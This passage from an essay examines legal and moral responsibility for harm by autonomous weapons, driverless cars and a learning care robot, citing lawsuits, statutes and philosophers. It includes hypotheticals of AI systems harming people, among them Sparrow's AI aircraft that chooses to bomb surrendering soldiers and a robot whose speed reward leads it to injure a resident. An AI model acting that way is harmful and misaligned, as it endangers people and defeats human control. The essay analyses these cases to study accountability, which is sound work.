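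Proportionality depends on what she expected when she decided to attack, not on what later happened. Having just seen an empty road, she expected no civilian deaths, and the arrival of the bus does not make her decision unlawful. Suppose instead that her observation was several hours old, so that the chance of a bus was back to 5%. If "expected" means the most likely outcome, she should still have expected no deaths. If she has to weight each outcome by its probability, she should have expected

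0.05 × 30 = 1.5 deaths,

and weighed these against the military value of the radar. The treaty does not choose between the two readings.

The choice matters more if she launches twenty munitions at twenty such radars. Each has a 5% chance of hitting a bus, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A lawyer who treats each launch as a separate attack and considers only the most likely outcome would conclude that she expected no deaths from any of them. A lawyer who treats the launches as a single attack and weights each outcome by its probability would conclude that she should have expected thirty deaths. A court could not decide between these methods just by classifying the machine as a weapon.

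The law also requires precautions. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check the target and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules. Carelessness can be enough to breach these duties. The duty to call off the attack cannot help the passengers if the munition has no radio link, but defenders of existing law can reasonably answer that if the commander also had a munition with a camera and a link, choosing the one she could not recall may itself have been the breach. A person made that choice, and investigators can examine it. If she had only munitions without a link, they would have to ask whether she should have waited, closed the road or left the radar alone.

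### When the commander or the state is liable

Breaking these rules is not always a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it intentionally, knowing that it would cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who honestly but carelessly believed that the road was empty did not have that knowledge. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", and in the case of General Galić the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word as including recklessness. On that reading, a commander who knew that a bus might well be there and did not care could be guilty. A commander who was only careless would not be guilty of a war crime, though she might face a lesser charge under her own country's military law.

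Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can also be criminally liable for her forces' crimes if she knew, or should have known, about them and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but the rule requires a crime by someone under her command, and a munition cannot commit one. The rule could therefore apply if a subordinate deliberately programmed the munition to attack buses, but not if the software confused a bus with a launcher.

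The need to prove intent or knowledge protects people who use ordinary weapons too. In October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The American military found that some of its personnel had broken the law of war, but that this was not a war crime because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. It disciplined sixteen people and prosecuted none. It paid the families of the dead $6,000 each and the injured $3,000 each.

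The state's liability is wider, because it is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war and must make good the damage even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm connected with its occupation of Congolese territory. This part of the defenders' case is strong, since a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon acts for the state as much as one who fires a rifle.

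However, the state owes compensation only if someone broke a rule. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the bus arrived afterwards, the passengers died in a lawful attack, and international law gives their families no right to payment. The comparison between a weapon and a product fails here, because a company may have to pay for an accident that it took every reasonable step to prevent, but a state at war generally does not.

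### One crash under civil law

Suppose a driverless taxi fails to detect a woman crossing the road and breaks her leg. She can receive compensation even if nobody intended to hurt her. What she has to prove depends on the country and the kind of claim, and prosecutors who want to punish someone must meet a different test.

| Legal route | What must be shown | Does anyone's state of mind matter? |
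|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person or company took less than reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Intent does not, but what a careful company would have known does |
| Product liability | The car or its software had a defect that caused the injury | Usually not |
| Strict liability of the vehicle's keeper | The operation of the vehicle caused the injury | No |
| Criminal prosecution | A person or company committed a defined offence | Usually, as intent, knowledge, recklessness or serious carelessness |

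Negligence is the hardest of the civil claims to apply to a car without a driver, because it is unclear whose care to judge. If the court asks whether the engineers were careful, the woman needs experts to examine the design and testing of a trained network, and their fees may exceed the damages for her leg. She may need only a video if the court instead asks whether the car drove as a careful person would. Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen favour this second approach, in which the law treats the software as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same care as a human driver, and the manufacturer pays if it falls short. This seems fairer to the woman, who should not have to prove more because the company removed the driver.

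Claims over a defective product raise a related difficulty. In many American states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. An engineer can point to a better valve for a set of brakes, but the alternative to a neural network might be the same network trained on another million miles of driving data, and it is hard to show what the retrained car would have done that night.

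German law avoids both difficulties. The keeper of a vehicle, normally the owner or the company that runs it, must pay for injuries that its operation causes, unless they result from an event beyond anyone's control, such as an extraordinary natural disaster. The law caps liability for deaths and injuries at €5 million, or €10 million if automated driving caused the accident. The keeper's insurer usually pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The rule also covers driverless taxis, because it does not depend on what a driver did.

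### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's revised rules on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, define software as a product, so the developer of a car's driving system can be liable alongside the carmaker. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects it introduces in later updates and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

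The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as sensor records. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

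The manufacturer still has some defences. In some countries, it is not liable if the state of scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. After an accident caused by distribution shift, a company might argue that no test could have revealed how its network would react to a scene nobody had imagined. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this argument. The outcome would depend partly on how specifically a court describes the defect, since the company could have known that strange scenes would occur even if it could not have predicted this one.

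The directive has been in force since December 2024, but an injured person must generally rely on the national legislation that implements it, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date. A car sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, even if it crashes in 2030. A software update could change this, because the new directive's preamble treats a product that software has substantially modified as newly placed on the market. Companies will no doubt dispute which updates are substantial.

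### The British Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must apply for authorisation and accept responsibility for how a car drives itself, becoming its "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that result from how the car drives itself. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car gives proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a car needs nobody in charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

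If the car speeds, the Act lets regulators fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend the authorisation, rather than simply transferring the driver's criminal liability to the company. Criminal law applies mainly to dishonesty. A company commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers can also be prosecuted. This division seems reasonable because prosecutors do not have to find a guilty mind in the software, and they know how to prove that a manager concealed a report.

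Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate the victims when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Much of this is not yet in operation. The 2024 Act received royal assent in May 2024, but it relies on detailed regulations and a vehicle approval system. In June 2025 the government said it expected the full Act to be working in the second half of 2027. It also planned to bring forward permits for small pilot services, which are not full authorisations, to spring 2026. On that timetable, no company will take over responsibility for a car's driving under the main scheme before 2027.

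### Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

The best-known accident involving a car without a driver happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and then fled. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

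Cruise settled with the woman, and press reports put the amount between $8 million and $12 million. She did not have to wait for a court to decide whether the network was defective or the engineers careless. Cruise also omitted the dragging from a report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid trial if it kept to the terms. It had already agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500.

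These penalties come to about $2.1 million, much less than the reported settlement. Losing its permit hurt the company more. California suspended its driverless service three weeks after the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The law held the company answerable, but the criminal case concerned what people told the government. No individual faced a criminal charge for designing or approving software that could cause a car to drag someone along the road.

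*Benavides v. Tesla* went to a jury, but it concerned driver assistance rather than an autonomous robot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and while he looked for it the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. He later settled with the victims' side.

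In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury must have thought Tesla's behaviour much worse than an ordinary mistake. Tesla said it would appeal, and plaintiffs are not paid while an award is under appeal.

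The verdict shows that a jury can hold the maker of a trained driving system partly responsible even when the driver was plainly careless. It gives less guidance about a driverless taxi, because the jury did not have to decide what happens when there is no driver to take two-thirds of the blame, as McGee did. Evidence was also a problem. According to press reports, the plaintiffs relied on an expert to recover crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find the data. Many injured people could not afford such an expert, and the European power to order disclosure might help them more than another definition of a defect.

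An accident in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is closer to the case without a driver. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school, and the child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. The federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

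Waymo's comparison supports its car only from the moment the child appeared. A careful driver might already have slowed down after seeing the school, the other children and the parked cars. A court applying the human standard would have to consider both points. An investigation does not decide liability, though, and no American jury seems to have returned a verdict as significant as *Benavides* over a car with nobody at the wheel. Settlements may be good for the injured, but they set no precedent for later courts. Prosecutors charged the safety driver after the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, but they have fewer people to charge when a car has no driver.

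### The missing prosecution

There appears to be no publicly known prosecution over a strike by an autonomous weapon. This is weak evidence that existing law is not enough, because prosecutors have had few strikes to consider and many of the facts are secret. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites two incidents in Ukraine. In the first, according to a Ukrainian drone maker, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years ago, after software had identified the targets. Even if his account is accurate, there may have been nothing to prosecute, because killing enemy soldiers in battle is normally lawful.

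The second incident is a better test because the victims were three civilians, killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing laws govern human decisions and do not fit weapons that select targets without human intervention. Russia and the United States could answer that somebody still decided to launch the drone. But prosecutors would have to find that person and show what he intended or knew, perhaps from broken circuit boards and records held by the Russian army. Only a few months after the attack, it is too early to conclude that prosecutors will fail.

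An older case shows that the victims of a weapon system may get little from existing law even when everyone knows who used it. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew used Aegis, a computerised air-defence system, but people decided to fire. No one went on trial. Some of the victims' families sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because the deaths had resulted from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

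The manufacturers therefore paid nothing, even though the families argued in part that the system had been badly designed. American courts also protect military contractors in peacetime if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. This weakens the claim that the law makes both manufacturers and users answerable. An arms company that sells the army a defective vision system may not have to pay for the resulting injuries, even though a taxi company that sells a similar driving system might.

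*Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’…* (2026), an article on the Northern Irish site Slugger O'Toole, argues that the law already makes drone operators responsible for attacks on civilians, and that the difficulty is finding a court that can get hold of a defendant. It describes an attack in Kherson on 4 August, when a Russian drone controlled by a person followed a market trader called Yuriy. He held up a handful of garlic to its camera to show that he was selling vegetables, but the drone exploded anyway, leaving him with concussion and shrapnel wounds. A United Nations commission had found in 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the area amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court can consider crimes committed in Ukraine and has issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over other attacks, but it has no police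 force.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a person at the controls guarantees justice, but autonomy may still affect a prosecution. The operator in Kherson was watching live video when Yuriy held up the garlic, so a prosecutor could use that as evidence that the operator knew he was attacking a civilian. If the drone had chosen Yuriy by itself, nobody might have seen him do so.

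## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning robot does

Some philosophers think that when a robot has learned its own behaviour, often nobody deserves moral blame for the harm it does, even if the law makes someone pay and a person who caused the same harm would plainly be at fault. They call this a responsibility gap, because blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for it.

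An imaginary case makes the arguments easier to compare. A nursing home rents a robot that carries meals and laundry. The robot keeps learning while it works, and its software gives it a higher score for quicker deliveries. The maker ran 10,000 test deliveries without a collision, the home tried the robot for a month, and an inspector approved it. Some weeks later, the robot learns that it can save time by squeezing between the dayroom chairs and the wall. When an 84-year-old woman gets up and steps back, the robot knocks her over and she breaks her hip.

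The family of someone harmed by a learning robot may want someone to take the blame, someone to pay and someone to explain what happened. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian may have to do all three, but a person can owe one of these without owing the others. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) criticizes much of the writing on responsibility gaps for conflating different senses of responsibility.

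### A machine that no manual describes

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
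2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that specifies what it will do. An operator who follows the manual can predict the machine and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so nobody can specify its behaviour in advance.
4. The operator therefore cannot predict what it will do, and neither can the maker.
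5. Nobody else has enough control either, so nobody is responsible.

In Matthias's example, even a candle has an implicit manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The nursing-home robot fits neither case. The staff used it as instructed, and the software looked for quicker routes, as the engineers intended.

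Matthias thinks programmers lost some control when they moved from written rules to trained networks, and lose more when a network keeps learning in use. Such a machine has to make some mistakes because it learns by trial and error. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the optimum, but not that the lift will come for this particular passenger.

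The argument applies best to robots that learn in use, and less well to a driverless taxi with a frozen model. The nursing home's supplier could also have frozen the robot's software after the trial, so the loss of control was partly the supplier's choice. Matthias answers such objections by arguing that fixed programs cannot handle complex and changing surroundings, and that most people would not want to give up the machines that can. That may be true of planetary exploration, but a robot can deliver lunch without working out new routes.

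Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He doesn't find this troubling, so he also needs to explain why a learning robot's accident should trouble anyone more. His answer seems to be partly that such accidents will become common, but that wouldn't make them different in kind from the accident on Mars.

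### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives a reason to be troubled, at least in war. In its example, an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

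Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives cannot learn who killed them and why. He then considers three candidates for that responsibility.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, they built the weapon to make choices they did not prescribe. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

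Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. An artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target because she knew that some would. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for the weapons that existed when he wrote. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders would influence what it does but not determine it, so punishing her for the result would be unfair.

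The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires the offender to suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy or remorse. Destroying a robot or docking its wages would not be enough. If a robot could suffer in this way, people would have to mourn it like a soldier, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

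He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to bear full responsibility. An army that uses autonomous weapons must therefore be unfair either to the victims, if it blames nobody, or to the commander, if it blames her for something she could not control.

The comparison with children shows how much independence Sparrow has in mind. The aircraft in his example has something like reasons of its own, whereas a munition that dives at a radar signal is much closer to an artillery shell. Sparrow says the same of the weapons of 2007, so his argument does not condemn every weapon that meets the usual definition of autonomy.

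His moral premise also doesn't carry over to the nursing home. Nobody thinks a hospital acts unjustly whenever a patient is injured and no one can be blamed, since patients sometimes react badly to drugs their doctors had good reason to prescribe. But the manager who rented the robot is in much the same position as the commander. The maker told her the robot would find its own routes, and she put it to work, but she didn't choose the route behind the chairs.

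### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher focuses more on what people will want after robots hurt them than on whether a practice is just. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but usually neither they nor their makers will deserve that kind of blame, so the wish to punish will have no proper target.

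Danaher separates this retribution gap from a gap in liability. Legislators can close the liability gap with insurance funds or rules that make companies pay regardless of fault. But money does not satisfy someone who wants a wrongdoer punished. Danaher cites the public calls after the 2008 financial crisis for individual bankers to suffer, not only their banks. He also cites experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, in which people who said they favoured deterrence often chose punishments according to what the offender deserved.

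Someone who believes that punishment should depend on what people deserve can reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but worries that people will find a scapegoat. In the nursing home, this might well be the care assistant who was in the dayroom and looked away for a moment. People can also direct their wish to punish at the machines. After a test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at driverless vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

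Letting people blame the robot would be a poor solution. Danaher describes studies in which people held robots less responsible when the robots looked less human or explained what they were doing. Neither feature should affect whether a robot deserves blame. A manufacturer could exploit this by building a humanlike robot that doesn't explain its actions, so that people would blame the robot when the company deserved it.

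*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the feelings themselves with a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief's origins give no reason to trust it. This might persuade a philosopher to stop treating the wish for retribution as a guide to what is right, but probably not the woman's son. The risk to the care assistant depends on what he feels.

### Four gaps instead of one

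Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The nursing home provides an example of each.

| Gap | What is missing | In the nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody intended the injury or was clearly careless |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to those it affects | The manager cannot tell the woman why a robot in her care went behind the chairs |
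| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | The inspector cannot explain the approval, because the maker keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and act on them | The engineers thought the home would watch what the robot learned, and the home thought the engineers would |

Distinguishing several responsibility gaps is a clear improvement on describing a single one, because people can close some of them by ordinary effort even if the gap in culpability remains. For example, the maker can give inspectors access to the software, and the contract can name the person who reviews new routes each week. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the views that the problem is insoluble, that it is imaginary, and that a new law or technical tool can solve it alone. They want people to design the whole system of machines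 and institutions for meaningful human control.

The table also shows how quickly the gap in culpability can shrink. If each side assumed the other was watching the robot, someone was probably careless, and the family has a person to blame.

### Who caused the fall

Nobody can be blamed for an injury they did nothing to cause, and causes can be hard to separate. Suppose a visitor was pushing a wheelchair past the woman at the same moment, and the robot and the wheelchair each blocked the same two ways out. If only one had been removed, both ways out would still have been blocked, so by the simple test of whether removing something would have given her more options, neither reduced them.

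George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, propose a measure for such cases. It compares the moves actually open to a person with those that would have been open if a whole group had stayed still:

group score = (moves open if the group had stayed still − moves actually open) ÷ moves open if the group had stayed still.

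Suppose the woman had six safe moves, but would have had eight if both the robot and the wheelchair had stayed still. The pair scores 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. Each scores zero on its own, because she would still have had only six moves if just one of them had stayed still. George and colleagues tested the measure in simulations, including one in which a robot crosses the path of several pedestrians. It identified influences that a measure for individuals missed.

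The measure might help an investigator who has a good record of everyone's movements. But it covers only those who were moving around the dayroom. It leaves out the people whose blame is in dispute, the engineer who chose to reward speed and the manager who rented the robot.

### Blame for taking the risk

Several philosophers deny that a responsibility gap opens when someone knowingly deploys an unpredictable machine. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that Sparrow's conclusion rests on the false assumption that the commander has no control over whether the weapon does harm, when she can decide not to launch it. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer similarly think that ordinary ideas of responsibility can handle these cases. A man who lets an excitable dog loose in a playground is responsible if it knocks over a child, even though the dog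 acted on its own and he didn't know which child it would be.

On this view, Matthias asks for the wrong kind of knowledge. The manager could be responsible for the risk of a fall without foreseeing this one. Matthias mentions statistics only in a footnote, where he dismisses them because they are no guarantee against error. But a person can be to blame for running a risk of a known size, and statistics are the natural way to measure it.

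The 10,000 test deliveries show what the manager might have known. If the true rate were 3 collisions in every 10,000 deliveries, the chance of a perfect test would be

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The test is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, but not that it is much lower. A robot making 50 deliveries a day makes 18,250 a year, and at 3 collisions per 10,000 deliveries it would cause five or six collisions a year. Among people in their eighties, some of these would break bones. The test also covers only the robot as it was before it started learning in the home. A manager who knew all this and rented the robot anyway took a serious risk of injuring other people, and it seems fair to blame her for that. If the maker showed her only the words "no collisions", the maker deserves more of the blame.

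Schulzke also rejects Sparrow's conclusion in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, and uses the military chain of command to determine who is responsible. This is sensible, since a general who orders the use of a poorly tested weapon is more to blame than the lieutenant who switches it on. A nursing home also has a hierarchy, but the robot's maker is usually not part of it.

Blame for taking a risk differs somewhat from blame for causing an injury. Suppose that 1,000 homes rent the robot on the same evidence and only one woman falls. All 1,000 managers took the same risk, so if blame depends on the risk, they all deserve the same modest amount. The woman's family will probably think the manager of her home deserves more. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It also arises without robots, as when one of two equally drunk drivers gets home safely and the other kills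 someone.

Danaher's argument survives in this reduced form. He holds that retributive blame requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and he expects whatever blame remains to be divided among a large team of engineers, leaving each with very little. A broken hip may then be far worse than anything any one person deserves to suffer for it. But many car crashes involve the same mismatch between harm and blame.

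### More flexible ways of holding responsible

Daniel Tigard denies the gap for another reason in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes demanding an answer, judging character and imposing a penalty. The family can demand answers from the home even if nobody deserves a penalty. Staff can also respond to the robot itself by correcting it, trusting it less or taking it off the ward.

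Tigard is right that people already adjust these practices to the person they are dealing with, as when they scold a toddler without thinking him wicked. His view is less convincing when it extends to the machine. The staff also fix a leaking tap, but they do not hold it responsible for the flood. If correcting the robot is all that remains of responsibility, the question of who wronged the woman is still unanswered.

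### Whether the gap does any harm

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that responsibility gaps may sometimes arise but sees little reason to worry about them. He argues that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is still to blame, however autonomous the machine. A gap is plausible only where everyone behaved well, and then it is unclear why anyone should be blamed.

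One worry is that people who know they will escape blame may take less care. Königs answers that they will not escape it if they are careless. The nursing home's manager still has a reason to ask about the test results, because failing to ask would itself be blameworthy.

Marc Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position contradicts itself. He thinks a responsibility gap that is not a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. In his view, one can consistently deny that the gap exists, but not accept that it exists and deny that it is a problem. Königs had already answered that if a gap is by definition a problem, he would deny that there are any gaps. This answer seems sufficient, because a definition cannot show that a careful nursing home has done anything regrettable beyond the injury itself.

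Champagne's better point is about deterrence. Blame discourages people from causing harm, but it cannot discourage a robot that feels nothing. He also argues that one cannot ask engineers to foresee and limit what an autonomous robot will do, because a truly autonomous robot's actions have no causal link to its makers. But he applies this only to autonomy in a strict sense, resembling free will, and says that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. The nursing-home robot went behind the chairs because it had learned to seek a high score under rules that engineers chose. The engineers could have subtracted points for passing close to people. Champagne's argument may apply to some future robot, but it does not excuse the makers of this one.

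The dispute over incentives is partly about what can be proved. Königs assumes that others can recognise carelessness. But if only the maker's engineers can understand the training records, a careless engineer may escape blame by saying that the robot learned the route by itself. The engineer would still deserve blame, but the lack of evidence could weaken the incentive to be careful, just as a gap in responsibility would.

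### Accepting responsibility without being to blame

If nobody is already responsible for a harm, perhaps someone can volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that people can also take responsibility after the harm occurs. The director of the nursing home might sign a statement before the robot arrives, or visit the woman in hospital and say that the home takes responsibility for her fall.

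Accepting responsibility in advance answers part of Sparrow's complaint about fairness, because the commander is no longer punished for something she never agreed to answer for. It also gives her a reason to refuse a weapon she does not trust. But an army or a care company could make signing a condition of the job, and the person who signed would then tend to be someone junior who needed the job too much to refuse. This is presumably why Champagne and Tonkens look to people of high standing.

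It is doubtful whether anyone can volunteer for blame. A mother whose son breaks a window can't make herself the one who broke it, but she can take on the duties that usually come with blame, such as apologising, paying for the damage and making sure it does not happen again. Writing with a colleague in 2023 about opaque medical software, Nyholm and Lang similarly hold that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for things for which they are not strictly to blame, and that such software would then be permissible.

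Goetze thinks computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they are not to blame, because the systems are so closely connected with their own agency. Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own makes this plausible. Most people would think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels and drove on. The engineers who train a robot are further from an accident than the driver, and there are more of them, so their duty is probably weaker and easier to ignore. A company could strengthen it by deciding in advance which engineers will meet a victim's family.

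### From a gap in blame to a gap in control

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the debate has concentrated on responsibility gaps when it should focus on control gaps. A control gap exists when a machine's control over its own behaviour does not keep the risk at a morally acceptable level. They argue that harm caused by an autonomous machine may be nobody's fault, and that otherwise designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who allowed the risk are indirectly to blame.

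For the nursing home, this means comparing the robot with the alternatives. Suppose that human porters knock over one resident for every 50,000 deliveries. The test's 10,000 deliveries are too few to show that the robot is as safe. The home would need about 150,000 deliveries without a collision to have the same degree of confidence, and the robot would have to stay unchanged afterwards. The home could instead keep the robot out of the dayroom while anyone is there. Either measure would do more to protect residents than arguing about who deserves blame for a past collision.

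This is probably the most useful way to frame the matter before an accident. It also makes sense of Matthias's examples, since an adaptive lift that occasionally keeps someone waiting is an acceptable risk, but a robot that occasionally breaks a hip may not be. However, the idea of a control gap does not determine how much risk is acceptable or who may decide. The home saves on wages while the residents bear the risk, perhaps without having been asked.

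It also seems to leave out people harmed by an acceptable risk. If the robot was safer than a porter and everyone was careful, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can call the woman's injury a blameless accident. She may accept this and still think the home owes her more than it would owe someone who tripped over her own slippers.

### Making the robot a legal person

Another proposal is to give the machine its own legal status. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it.

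Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) revive the idea of machine personhood in a different form in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they are mainly concerned with software agents, but much of their reasoning would apply to robots. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately for practical reasons. A machine could then be sued without having the right to vote, and without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious.

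Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind companies in several countries, so courts in many places allow a claim against the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims. They think something similar will be needed for machines with no identifiable owner, such as one that keeps earning money and paying its own bills after its owner dies. Requiring every machine to have a human sponsor would not be enough, in their view, because sponsors can disappear or argue that they did not foresee what the machine did.

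A robot is easier to seize than a program because it has a body. But its learned behaviour can be copied into another robot in minutes, as Leibo and colleagues point out about software, so a court might impound one machine while an identical one kept working. They suggest registering machines and recording each one's lineage to prevent this.

The nursing-home robot has an easily identified owner, and for such machines legal personhood could make things worse. Leibo and colleagues discuss, as one historical model, the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business and that also capped the owner's liability. Suppose the robot has a fund of £50,000 and the woman's care costs £200,000. If she can claim only from the robot, she or the taxpayer must pay the other £150,000, and the company that chose to reward speed pays nothing more. Legislators could avoid this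 by making the company liable for the rest, but then the robot's personhood would add little.

Giving a robot personhood would not provide anyone to blame either. Leibo and colleagues argue that a machine with property has something to lose, so penalties could deter it. This might work on a machine trained to protect its money. But the machine would still not suffer in the sense Sparrow requires for punishment, and taking the robot's fund would give the son no more satisfaction than taking the company's.

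### What the family can still ask for

Liability is the easiest form of responsibility to defend here, because someone can be required to pay for the woman's care without having known about the shortcut or controlled the robot at that moment. Legislators can make the keeper of a dangerous machine pay for harm even when the keeper is not at fault, as German law does for cars. Matthias assumes that liability requires control when he argues against holding anyone liable, but many legal systems have never made control a requirement.

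The duty to explain also remains, although it changes. Probably nobody can fully explain why the network preferred that route at that moment. But the engineers can say what they rewarded, what they tested and what they left out, and the manager can say what she knew when she rented the robot. The robot's ability to learn does not make these human decisions any harder to explain. A home that uses a learning robot can also be expected to keep logs, so that there is at least a record of the route. Someone who has done nothing wrong may still owe an explanation, just as a careful surgeon does when an operation fails.

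It is less certain that anyone deserves blame. The supplier does if it hid the limits of its tests, and so does the manager if he or she ignored near misses in the robot's first week. But if they had good evidence that the robot was safer than a porter, watched what it learned and acted quickly on every warning, nobody deserves blame, and calling this a gap may wrongly suggest that a culprit has yet to be found. In war, this conclusion is harder to accept for anyone who shares Sparrow's view that we owe it to the enemy to have someone answer for each killing. A commander can answer for deciding to take a risk, but Sparrow doubts that this is enough when the weapon selected the target.

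### What would settle the matter

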